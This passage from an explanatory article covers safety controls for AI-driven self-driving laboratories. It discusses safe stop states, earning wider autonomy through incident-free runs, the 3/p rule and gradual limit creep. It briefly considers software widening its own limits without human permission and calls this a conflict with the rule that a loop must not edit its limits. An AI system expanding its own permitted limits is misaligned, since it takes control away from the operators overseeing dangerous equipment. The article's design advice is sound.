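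Finally, the pause has to leave the equipment in a safe state. The Toronto emergency stop blocks new requests but lets an injection finish if it has already started, which is reasonable for a seven-minute analysis. A heater needs to return to a safe temperature, and Zhang and colleagues' example includes a command for this. For some reactions, the safest response is to stop adding ingredients but keep the stirring and cooling on, because cutting all the power could cause an accident.

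The operator therefore has to define a safe state for each instrument and test it. Nobody used the emergency stop during the Toronto campaign. A laboratory could test its own emergency stop by running a protocol with water and triggering it at several points, including while the robot holds a plate.

### Widening the limits after safe runs

Narrow limits make sense for a new loop, but repeated stops for work that has gone well many times waste time and can tire reviewers. *Safe-SDL* proposes giving a system more independence after it completes enough operations without an incident, typically hundreds. An incident automatically reduces that independence until people find the cause and verify the correction.

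Hundreds of safe operations can rule out a high failure rate but not a rare disaster. Under the 3/p rule used for staged rollouts, 300 operations without an incident rule out an incident rate of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, but ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 operations. A record of safe runs is therefore a better reason to relax limits on wasted plates than limits on toxic gas.

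The past runs also have to resemble the next ones, because three hundred safe reactions at 40°C provide little evidence about the safety of a reaction at 60°C. Cong compares laboratory AI with self-driving cars, which GEN reports crash 68% less often per mile than human drivers in the same environment. But a discovery loop keeps testing conditions that nobody has tried, so its past record may be less useful than a car's record on familiar roads.

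The search can create pressure to widen its limits. In Toronto, the best well contained the highest dose of permanganate on the plate, so an obvious next experiment would use more. If each of five campaigns ends at the edge of its range and people raise the limit by 20% each time, each increase may look small to the person who approves it, but the final limit will be about two and a half times the original.

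To prevent this, the approval card should show the original limit, the current limit, and evidence from the new range. The count of safe runs should restart when the model, instrument or material changes, because the old record came from a different system.

*Safe-SDL* also suggests research into limits that adapt as the system learns. If the software can widen those limits without permission, this conflicts with the rule that a loop must not edit its own limits. It would be safer to let the software tighten them immediately but require a person to approve any expansion.

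Equipment can drift even if the limits stay the same. A pump may deliver slightly less each week, or a temperature sensor may slowly lose accuracy. *Safe-SDL* lists drift over weeks or months as a problem that current frameworks do not fully address. A loop can check for drift by measuring a standard sample at regular intervals and halting if the result moves too far from its original value.
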